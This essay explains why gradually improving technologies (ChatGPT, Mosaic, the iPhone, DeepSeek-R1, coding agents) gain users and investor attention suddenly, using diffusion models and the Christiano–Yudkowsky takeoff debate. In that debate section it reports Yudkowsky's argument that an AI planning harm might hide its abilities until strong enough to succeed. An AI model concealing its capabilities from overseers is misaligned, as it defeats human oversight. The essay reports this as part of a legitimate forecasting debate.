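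As a share of people online, the web spread at least as widely as ChatGPT did in the same time. Twenty-eight months after Mosaic 1.0, the web had ten million users, equal to about a quarter of the number of people online at the end of 1994. Even if the online population had since doubled, the web's share would have been 13%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users 28 months after its launch, or about 9% of the roughly 5.5 billion people online. The web figures are rough, and ChatGPT was unavailable in some countries, including China. But the comparison suggests that ChatGPT's record growth in absolute numbers was due in large part to the size of the internet by 2022.

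The comparison with the iPhone is weakest on surprise. Apple planned a major release, announced it months ahead and beat the ambitious sales target it had published, whereas OpenAI expected a minor release. Mosaic is closer, since its developers announced it on a specialist mailing list and the press took months to notice. But the developers had also set out to reach as many people as possible.

Mosaic and the iPhone also depended more than ChatGPT did on what other people added. A browser was of limited use when there were only 130 sites to visit, and the iPhone became much more versatile once outside developers could sell apps. ChatGPT could write a letter or explain a piece of code on its first day, so its use could jump immediately, whereas use of the web had to grow along with its content.

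Kahn also saw a warning for OpenAI in Netscape's history. By Lashinsky's account, the browser company went from founding to oblivion in less than five years. Kahn suggested that OpenAI might likewise open the way to a future in which it had no part. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, that has not happened, although Google and Anthropic now compete closely with OpenAI.

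## DeepSeek-R1 and coding agents: public shocks since 2025

ChatGPT surprised mainly the public, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, surprised mainly investors and governments. The coding agents of late 2025 and 2026 surprised mainly software workers and their employers. R1 roughly matched an American model that people could already use, whereas coding agents spread while AI progress was accelerating.

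### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November, and OpenAI released the full o1 in December.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It also uses a method that reduces the memory needed to keep track of earlier text. DeepSeek had already tried both techniques in its previous model, V2, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

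The company first used V3's base model to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any human demonstrations of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer matched the known one or whether a piece of code worked. This training needed no human ratings, unlike InstructGPT's. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

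```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, so the model gradually learns ways of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

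R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The last stage also trained the model to be helpful and harmless.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek offered R1 in a free app and published its weights (the trained parameters) so anyone could download the model. The app soon overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record, according to The Edge Singapore.

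Shares in other companies that had gained from the AI boom fell too. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported drops of more than 19% for the chip company Broadcom and 20% for the power company Constellation Energy. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-wrote Mosaic, called DeepSeek's success "AI's Sputnik moment".

Much of the alarm came from a report that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. But that figure covered only V3's training run, not R1's additional training or DeepSeek's earlier research. DeepSeek had published the figure in December, a month before the shares fell.

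### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to check this figure and got about 2.5 million hours. V3 was cheap for a model of its quality, but its cost was about what existing theory would predict for its design.

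V3 does look like a large step when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on better chips and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 needed five months later.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a fairer comparison. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that Sonnet, trained about a year before V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by an amount that should halve the cost again. By these estimates, V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much to train as Sonnet, in line with the normal trend.

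By this reasoning, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. V3 was about seven months behind if Sonnet cost $20 million, and only six months ahead even if Sonnet cost $90 million. The comparison with Llama puts V3 about 1.3 years ahead at the same fourfold rate, but that lead would be smaller if Llama was unusually expensive for its quality.

Amodei had a stake in the question, because his company competes with DeepSeek and he favors limits on chip exports to China. His fourfold rate was also a guess. His former team at OpenAI had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone reduced costs 1.68-fold a year. At that slower rate, V3 would be about 11 months ahead of trend if Sonnet cost $30 million. Under all of these assumptions, V3 was at most a year and a half ahead of trend, so its cost was at most a modest discontinuity.

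R1 itself was even less of a jump. Amodei considered it essentially a copy of what OpenAI had done with o1, with similar results, and thought the extra training had probably been very cheap. o1 was the bigger advance. It scored 142.7 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months earlier. At the earlier pace of six points a year, that put o1 about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. R1 came after this jump and made this kind of model available for free.

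### Open weights, low price and Chinese origin

DeepSeek could still be important news even if V3's cost was on trend. Amodei himself wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, and he called this geopolitically significant. Other companies could also run R1 without DeepSeek's permission because its weights were open, whereas OpenAI had not released o1's weights. DeepSeek's free app and downloadable weights made it harder to charge high prices for similar models.

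R1 also showed users its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer. Amodei suspected this was one of the main reasons R1 drew attention. The public may have responded as much to how the model was presented as to the model itself, as with ChatGPT's chat format.

DeepSeek became part of Washington's debate over chip export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei disagreed, citing reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion, so it did not have far fewer chips than its American rivals. But DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If he was right, the controls were limiting DeepSeek even though they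 had not stopped it from building V3.

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more to train better models, rather than buying fewer chips. The rapid growth in data-center operators' capital spending in 2025 supports his argument. The shock lowered investors' valuation of Nvidia for a time, but investment in AI continued.

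### What coding agents can do

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a software task in many steps. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic first showed its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to TMTPost's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has the same name as the company's 2021 code model. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for work other than programming.

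The models behind these agents improved quickly. The table gives the time horizons that METR published in January 2026. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
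| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

By March 2026, METR had revised Opus 4.5's horizon to 4.9 hours and estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That increase of 1.3 doublings in less than 11 weeks put Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of METR's long-run trend for 2019–2025. But horizons had already been doubling every 89 days since 2024, and Opus 4.6 was only about six weeks ahead of that faster trend.

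This acceleration was real, at least in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. This held on three of its four measures, the exception being a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. The horizons themselves were much less certain and could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

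METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the time horizon had grown about eightfold in the year since Opus 4.5 and was nearly eight months ahead of the 2019–2025 trend. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

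The models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why coding improved so fast.

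Progress appears to have accelerated further since late 2025. After studying Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI contributing to AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

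### Revenue, users and software shares

Claude Code's revenue rose even faster than the models' measured abilities. The annualized figures below, from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), show what the product would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| February | About $2.5 billion |
| End of March | More than $6 billion |
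| End of April | More than $10 billion |
| June | More than $14 billion |

Claude Code took a year to reach $2.5 billion and about four more months to add $11.5 billion. Without earlier figures, we can't tell how far this departed from its earlier growth, but few companies could have planned for such a rise in their spending. Claude Code's growth then slowed. In the four weeks to 10 August, one tracking firm measured growth of 5.2% for Claude Code and 20.8% for Codex.

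Codex passed 20 million weekly users that month, about 2% of ChatGPT's audience, though the total may include people using a related OpenAI agent for office work. Coding agents still brought in a lot of money because employers would pay for them. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) describes a market that barely existed two years earlier. Work inside AI companies changed too. In May 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

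Investors reacted most sharply to a modest product update, a set of plug-ins that Anthropic released around the end of January 2026 to adapt Cowork to particular industries. The S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion in six trading days, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, and the legal-information company Thomson Reuters fell 18% in one day. Cowork had been available for about two weeks, and Opus 4.6 came out only after the worst of the fall (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*). The plug-ins showed investors a use for technology that already existed, much as ChatGPT had in 2022.

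After ChatGPT's launch, though, investors had favored companies whose employees could use AI in their work, whereas now they sold companies whose products AI agents might replace. The plug-ins do not explain all of the software industry's losses. According to WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026), Salesforce's shares were down 28% for the year in February and 45% over 12 months, so they had lost about a quarter of their value before 2026 began. Software shares regained a little of their value later in February, when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the companies that investors had expected it to harm.

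## Why gradually developed technologies can become popular suddenly

The size of a technical advance is a poor predictor of how quickly people respond to it. The table compares seven cases, including how much latent (existing but little-noticed) capability each had.

| Case | Technical step | Access or price | Latent capability | Response in use | Response in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Large, though only about half a year ahead of the trend in size | Paid API with a waiting list | High: good prompts brought out far more than most people saw | About two years to a million sign-ups | Small start-up deals |
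| InstructGPT, 2022 | Large gain in following instructions | New default on the same API | High: GPT-3 already had most of the abilities | No known jump | No known jump |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Small: a GPT-3.5 model trained on conversations | Free web page | High: developers had used GPT-3.5 models for eight months | A million users in five days, tens of millions in two months | Share prices within two weeks, capital spending after more than a year |
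| Mosaic, 1993 | Small: easier installation, pictures beside text | Free for noncommercial users | High: the web had worked since 1990 | Web traffic 1.4 to 2.5 years ahead of trend by the end of 1993 | First venture investment in Netscape after 17 months |
| iPhone, 2007 | Moderate: multi-touch screen, software designed for fingers | At least $499, then $199 with a contract a year later | Moderate: other phones had most of the functions | Biggest jump in sales after a year | Apple's shares rose on the day of the announcement |
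| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Small: roughly matched o1 | Free app and downloadable weights | High: OpenAI had already released o1 | Top of the App Store within weeks | Nvidia lost $589 billion in a day |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Large: time horizons doubled about every three months | Mostly paid | Some: plug-ins showed new uses for existing agents | 20 million weekly Codex users by August 2026 | Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $14 billion in about four months |

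GPT-3 and InstructGPT were larger technical steps than ChatGPT, but people responded to them more slowly. ChatGPT, Mosaic and R1 all gave people free access to something that already existed in a less convenient form. But Meta's BlenderBot 3 was also free and flopped, while coding agents spread quickly among paying customers, so free access is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

A steadily improving technology can suddenly become popular if many people have similar minimum requirements for using it, if people copy one another, or if most people underestimate it until they see it work.

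### Requirements that lie close together

In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, Adner and Levinthal (2001) define a customer's "functionality threshold" as the lowest performance the customer will accept at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for an imprecise drill press, however cheap it is.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million potential users and its score on a quality test rises by four points a year. On average, people need it to score 60 before they will use it. In one version of this example, the standard deviation of the scores people need is 2 points, so about two-thirds of people need a score between 58 and 62. In the other version, the standard deviation is 10 points.

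| Year | Score | Users if requirements are close together (millions) | Users if requirements are spread out (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 3 | 58 | 16 | 42 |
| 4 | 62 | 84 | 58 |
| 5 | 66 | 99.9 | 73 |
| 6 | 70 | 100 | 84 |

Between years 3 and 4, the chatbot gains 68 million users in the first version and 16 million in the second, although its quality improves by four points in both.

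Requirements might cluster because many jobs involve a similar trade-off. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking a model's attempt takes six, the model saves time only if it is right on more than 60% of attempts. At exactly 60%, the user spends six minutes checking and, on average, another four redoing failed attempts. Everyone whose work has a similar ratio of checking time to time by hand would start to benefit at about the same level of accuracy.

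Some customers accept a product while it is still crude. According to Adner and Levinthal, the first market for photocopying machines consisted of firms that made master plates for offset printing, while ordinary offices still found the machines too complex and unreliable. GPT-3 was likewise more suitable for people who wanted a draft to edit than for people who wanted facts. ChatGPT may have passed a threshold for reliability, as Schulman suggested to Manke.

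Price can have a similar effect. If each person buys a product once its price falls below the most they are willing to pay, making it free can win over all of these people at once. But a free product still won't attract people who consider it useless, which may be why BlenderBot 3 failed.

### People who copy one another

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join in. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

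If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The small number of GPT-3 users is therefore weak evidence that few people wanted such a tool.

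Granovetter's rule for any set of thresholds is:

```
r(t + 1) = F[ r(t) ]
```

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

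Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. If every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, a random crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody willing to start and a 14% chance of having one person start but nobody follow. About half of the crowds drawn from the same population would therefore produce at most one rioter.

Real launches are probably less sensitive to one person than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before reaching their thresholds, or fail to act after reaching them:

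```
P(join) = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))
```

T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining at each step when only one person in 100 is rioting, so the missing person rarely stops the riot for long. This small randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's example. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. With millions of potential users, it hardly matters who the first few are, but use can still jump from a low level to a high one.

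The standard equation for the spread of new products comes from Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, who tested it on eleven products:

```
dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)
```

F is now the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product, dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted it. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt for reasons unrelated to the number of users, such as advertising or news, and q measures how strongly existing users attract others. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 0.1% a year at launch and about 25% a year once half of the eventual users have joined.

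These values are typical of products in developed countries, according to the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*. The table compares them with the values for a product that has the same q but gets much more outside publicity.

| Years after launch | Adopted if p = 0.001 | Adopted if p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 43% |
| 10 | 23% | 92% |
| 15 | 79% | 99% |

After five years, the little-publicized product has 2% of its eventual users and seems to be a failure, but it gains most of the rest in the next ten years without changing at all. According to *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, if q (the coefficient of imitation) is smaller than p (the coefficient of innovation), sales are highest at launch and then fall, as they do for blockbuster films.

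Continuing publicity, which p represents, explains ChatGPT's early growth more easily than copying alone. ChatGPT gained an average of 200,000 users a day in its first five days. If growth had then been purely exponential up to the lower estimate of 30 million users after two months, the number of new users would have had to drop to about 60,000 a day before climbing to nearly two million. But two counts are too few to estimate p and q, since Lilien and colleagues recommend at least four.

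People copy each other more when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* describes an old and a new technology that both improve gradually, and each works better when more people use it. Most people stay with the old one until use suddenly shifts to the new one. This model fits the web, which needed both readers and publishers, better than it fits ChatGPT.

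### Beliefs that lag behind the technology

People may ignore a useful technology because they think it is worse than it is. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, describes how someone might change their mind after hearing about other people's results:

```
new estimate = (n × average reported benefit + τ × old estimate) / (n + τ)
```

Here n is the number of reports, and τ is the number of reports that the old belief counts for. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot would save her two minutes per task, but it would really save ten. Using it takes five minutes, and her old belief counts for 20 reports. After 12 accurate reports, her estimate is (12 × 10 + 20 × 2) / 32 = 5 minutes, so she tries it.

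She would need a year to hear enough reports at one a month, but only an afternoon if a launch filled her social media feed with a dozen examples. Everyone who sees the same examples may change their mind that day. She would also need less evidence if the tool were easier to use. If using the chatbot took only three minutes, three reports would be enough.

Young found that when people learn from other users, adoption normally slows down at first. A few optimists adopt immediately, but once they have all done so, they are too few to produce much evidence for everyone else. Adoption can speed up from the start if many results arrive together. Farmers who planted hybrid corn, for example, saw one another's results at the end of each season. The many ChatGPT screenshots shared in the first days after the launch could have had the same effect.

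Screenshots are a biased sample because people share impressive or funny answers more often than dull ones. A viral launch can therefore lead people who underestimated a technology to overestimate it. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) includes people's own experience in its model of how these beliefs change. In the model, people choose between ChatGPT and a search engine each time they want information, and at first they are unsure how useful ChatGPT will be.

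### How long new products wait for a jump in sales

ChatGPT was not unusual in becoming popular long after the first products of its kind. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied the early sales of new household durables, goods that people keep for years. Their sample contained 31 product categories, according to the reading notes *Take-off Disruption*.

Golder and Tellis define takeoff in sales as the first year in which percentage growth crosses a threshold, which is higher for products with lower existing sales. In a made-up example, a rise from 1,000 to 3,000 units might not count, while a rise from 1 million to 2 million might. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in more than 90% of the categories.

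Sales increased by more than 400% on average at takeoff. The average delay between introduction and takeoff was six years for the 16 categories introduced after World War II, compared with 18 years for those introduced before it. By the time the postwar categories took off, the price had fallen to 63% of its original level, and only 1.7% of the market had bought the product.

By comparison, ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3's API, and the iPhone came out 13 years after IBM's Simon. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT was free and its makers counted users, not sales. But Golder and Tellis found that a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise is common among successful products, and they point out that many researchers missed this pattern because they used sales data only from the takeoff onwards.

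Many of the takeoffs happened near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100, which suggests that buyers' price limits cluster around round numbers. But companies may also cut prices because sales are growing, so this pattern does not prove that lower prices caused the takeoffs. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) put more weight on quality. They argue that the first versions of most inventions are primitive, and that sales take off after new companies enter the market and improve them.

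Personal computers fit both explanations. Their sales took off in 1982, according to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), after prices had fallen by an average of 20% a year since 1974. At that rate, a computer in 1982 cost about 17% of its 1974 price. New companies also kept entering the market during those eight years.

When a new product takes off depends on more than the technology. Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008), in *Global Takeoff of New Products*, followed 16 products in 31 countries and found that the delay before takeoff varied substantially with a country's culture and wealth. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway.

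### Which explanation fits which case

The best explanation for how investors reacted to DeepSeek-R1 and to Anthropic's plug-ins is that their beliefs had lagged behind the technology, since neither launch revealed much that they could not have known before.

The growth of coding agents looks more like a case of similar requirements. An agent that stops halfway through a job may save its user no time, so a longer time horizon can make many jobs worth handing over at once. Employers may also have copied competitors, and revenue figures cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

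Copying explains the web's growth well. The Bass equation predicts a nearly constant percentage growth rate while users are few, and the load on CERN's server grew about tenfold a year for three years. That corresponds to a q of about 2.3, more than four times the typical value for consumer products. Price and quality requirements better explain the iPhone's growth, because its biggest jump in sales followed a lower initial price and several improvements.

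InstructGPT made GPT-3's latent capability easier to use, but mainly for developers, so it had little effect on what the public believed.

ChatGPT probably needed all three mechanisms. If better quality alone had been enough, text-davinci-003 would have become popular too. OpenAI's employees already knew what the models could do and were much less excited than the public, which suggests that the launch corrected the public's beliefs. Most likely, the model had become reliable enough to be useful, and a free website then let people discover this and show one another.

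Experiments could have separated these causes. OpenAI could have put an older model behind the same chat page for some randomly chosen visitors. If quality requirements mattered most, far fewer of those visitors would have returned. OpenAI could also have shown some new users other people's conversations and compared how often they and other new users came back. Just before and just after the launch, researchers could have asked people what they thought a chatbot could do. A large change among people who had not yet tried ChatGPT would have been evidence for belief correction.

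The shape of the growth curve offers weaker evidence. Young proved that if people adopt a product only through contact with users, growth cannot speed up after half of the eventual users have joined, however much people differ in how easily they adopt. Growth can speed up after that point if people wait until enough others have joined or until they have seen enough good results. But two S-shaped curves can look almost identical even when contact alone could produce only one of them, so the test needs frequent, accurate counts. OpenAI has published ChatGPT's user numbers months apart, and nobody knows how many users it will eventually have.

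### Launches that nobody remembers

Famous launches make sudden success look more common than it is. Suppose companies release 200 easy-to-use versions of existing technologies, and ten of them cause a jump in use. If people remember all ten successes but only ten of the 190 failures, half of the launches they remember succeeded, even though only 5% of all the launches did.

Research on new products has had the same problem. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on past successes are too optimistic, and that little is known about the sales of failed products. An earlier study by Golder and Tellis found that about half of market pioneers fail, according to *Strategic Dynamic Models*, another set of course notes. The early market leaders that lasted entered about 13 years after the pioneers.

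The table at the start of this section includes five of its seven cases because they drew wide public attention, and the other two, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, because they led to ChatGPT. Several similar launches attracted little lasting use: OpenAI's 2022 chatbot demonstration, text-davinci-003, BlenderBot 3, Galactica, the Simon phone, and the Erwise and ViolaWWW browsers. Adding these seven reduces the share of successes from five in seven to five in 14. Even that is probably too high, because most people who know about these launches know of them only through the more famous products that followed.

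This bias matters most for estimating how likely a particular launch is to take off, which would require a list of launches drawn up before their results were known. It matters less for asking whether technologies that suddenly became popular had developed gradually beforehand, because that question starts with the successes.

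## What ChatGPT's release shows about takeoff predictions

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, which offers a small test of their views. The release supports Christiano's claim that AI systems improve gradually. It counts against two of his other assumptions, at least over periods of a year or two: that economic effects closely follow AI capabilities, and that investors anticipate those effects.

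### What Christiano predicted

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, turned the gradual view into a prediction about economic output. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, he expects a doubling in eight years before one in two. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. To double in n years, output has to grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

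| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth could become explosive in either a gradual or a sudden takeoff. In a gradual one, the world economy would first grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years, which everyone would notice.

Part of Christiano's argument is about profit. If investors would pay a huge sum for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth paying half as much for one that could merely transform the economy. The earlier AI's owners would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance. After the debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their estimate for his gradual version by about four points, to 69%.

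### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at roughly its usual pace until AI ended it. He argued that smooth improvement in the technology can have abrupt effects. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its jump from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but its jump from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky's own example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He thought AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold. Alexander found the comparison confusing because an AI's improvements don't decay as neutrons do, so any AI that can keep improving itself has already crossed the threshold.

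Yudkowsky also thought that people could nearly always find a smooth trend after the fact. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern Branwen replied that such scores do not show when a model will become useful. Yudkowsky called it a "shell game" to point to a smooth curve for text prediction and then expect AI's effects on the world to be smooth as well. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or scores on any test that people were already using.

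Yudkowsky also distrusted economic measures. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market, and an AI that planned to harm people might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed. An invention's predecessors can also go unnoticed in the market. He noted that in the year before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

### Testing the gradual view on ChatGPT

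The record supports the assumption that capability rises smoothly. GPT-3.5 was probably no more than about a year ahead of the trend when it came out in March 2022, and test scores did not jump when ChatGPT followed in November. Some individual skills did appear suddenly, such as GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers, so the assumption holds better for broad measures than for single tasks.

**Economic effects can lag behind capability.** Developers had been using GPT-3.5 models for eight months before tens of millions of other people did. Someone who tracked only use or revenue in October 2022 would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

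Christiano had argued that gaps of this kind should be rare because AI companies try hard to make their products useful. Yudkowsky had argued that humans became far more powerful than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but a chief executive who cared about profit would have opened one sooner.

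In 2022, however, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all holding back good chatbots, which left a lot of capability unused. Christiano had allowed for a similar situation, telling Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

A delay of eight months in one product hardly matters to a prediction about four-year doublings, and over longer periods revenue has followed capability. In early 2023, Christiano proposed a way to use revenue as evidence. Suppose that, on the abrupt view, the yearly revenue of general AI systems could stop growing anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before takeoff, with each tenfold step equally likely. On the gradual view, revenue passes through the whole range. The odds in favor of a gradual takeoff then rise by this factor:

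```
factor = 1 / (1 − log10(revenue / $10 million) / 6)
```

Revenue of $1 billion covers two of the six tenfold steps, so the factor is 1.5. Enterprise spending on AI coding alone reached $34 billion in 2026, which gives a factor of 2.4. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance of a gradual takeoff at about 71%.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that his belief in an abrupt takeoff doesn't predict the revenue of today's systems, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays. Byrnes is right that the range is arbitrary. But if ordinary AI had already transformed the economy, there would be less room for a sudden change later, so rising revenue is evidence for Christiano, though weak so far because $34 billion is about 0.03% of world output.

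Most investors did not see ChatGPT's breakthrough coming, contrary to the prediction that they would. Share prices reacted only after the launch, although investors could have tried GPT-3.5 models since March, and Nvidia's sales forecast still surprised analysts six months later. Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem in 2021, when he argued that a slightly worse system may well exist but may not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend heavily.

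Microsoft was an exception. It had backed OpenAI since 2019 and was discussing more funding before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI had the money to train GPT-4 before the public showed any interest, so a few well-informed investors may be enough for capability to rise smoothly. Most of the market can still be surprised, even when someone has funded every intermediate step.

### Whether crowded fields are smoother

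Christiano could reply that AI was still a small field in 2022. During the debate, he estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and expected spending to reach hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before takeoff. One strong team can leap ahead of everyone else in a small field, but in a crowded one, competitors have usually taken the intermediate steps already.

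The past two years are a better test of this argument, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Competition seems to have kept advances in capability small. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose from 144.6 to 158.6, and each new record was less than three points above the last. But progress still sped up. The total rise was equivalent to about 15 points a year, roughly twice the pace before reasoning models.

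The field's growth since 2022 has not made investors harder to surprise. Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek-R1's release, and software shares fell after Anthropic released plug-ins, although investors could have known most of the relevant facts beforehand. So the field's small size in 2022 does not explain well why markets missed ChatGPT, though it is a good defense of the claim that capability rises smoothly.

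### AlphaGo from inside and outside

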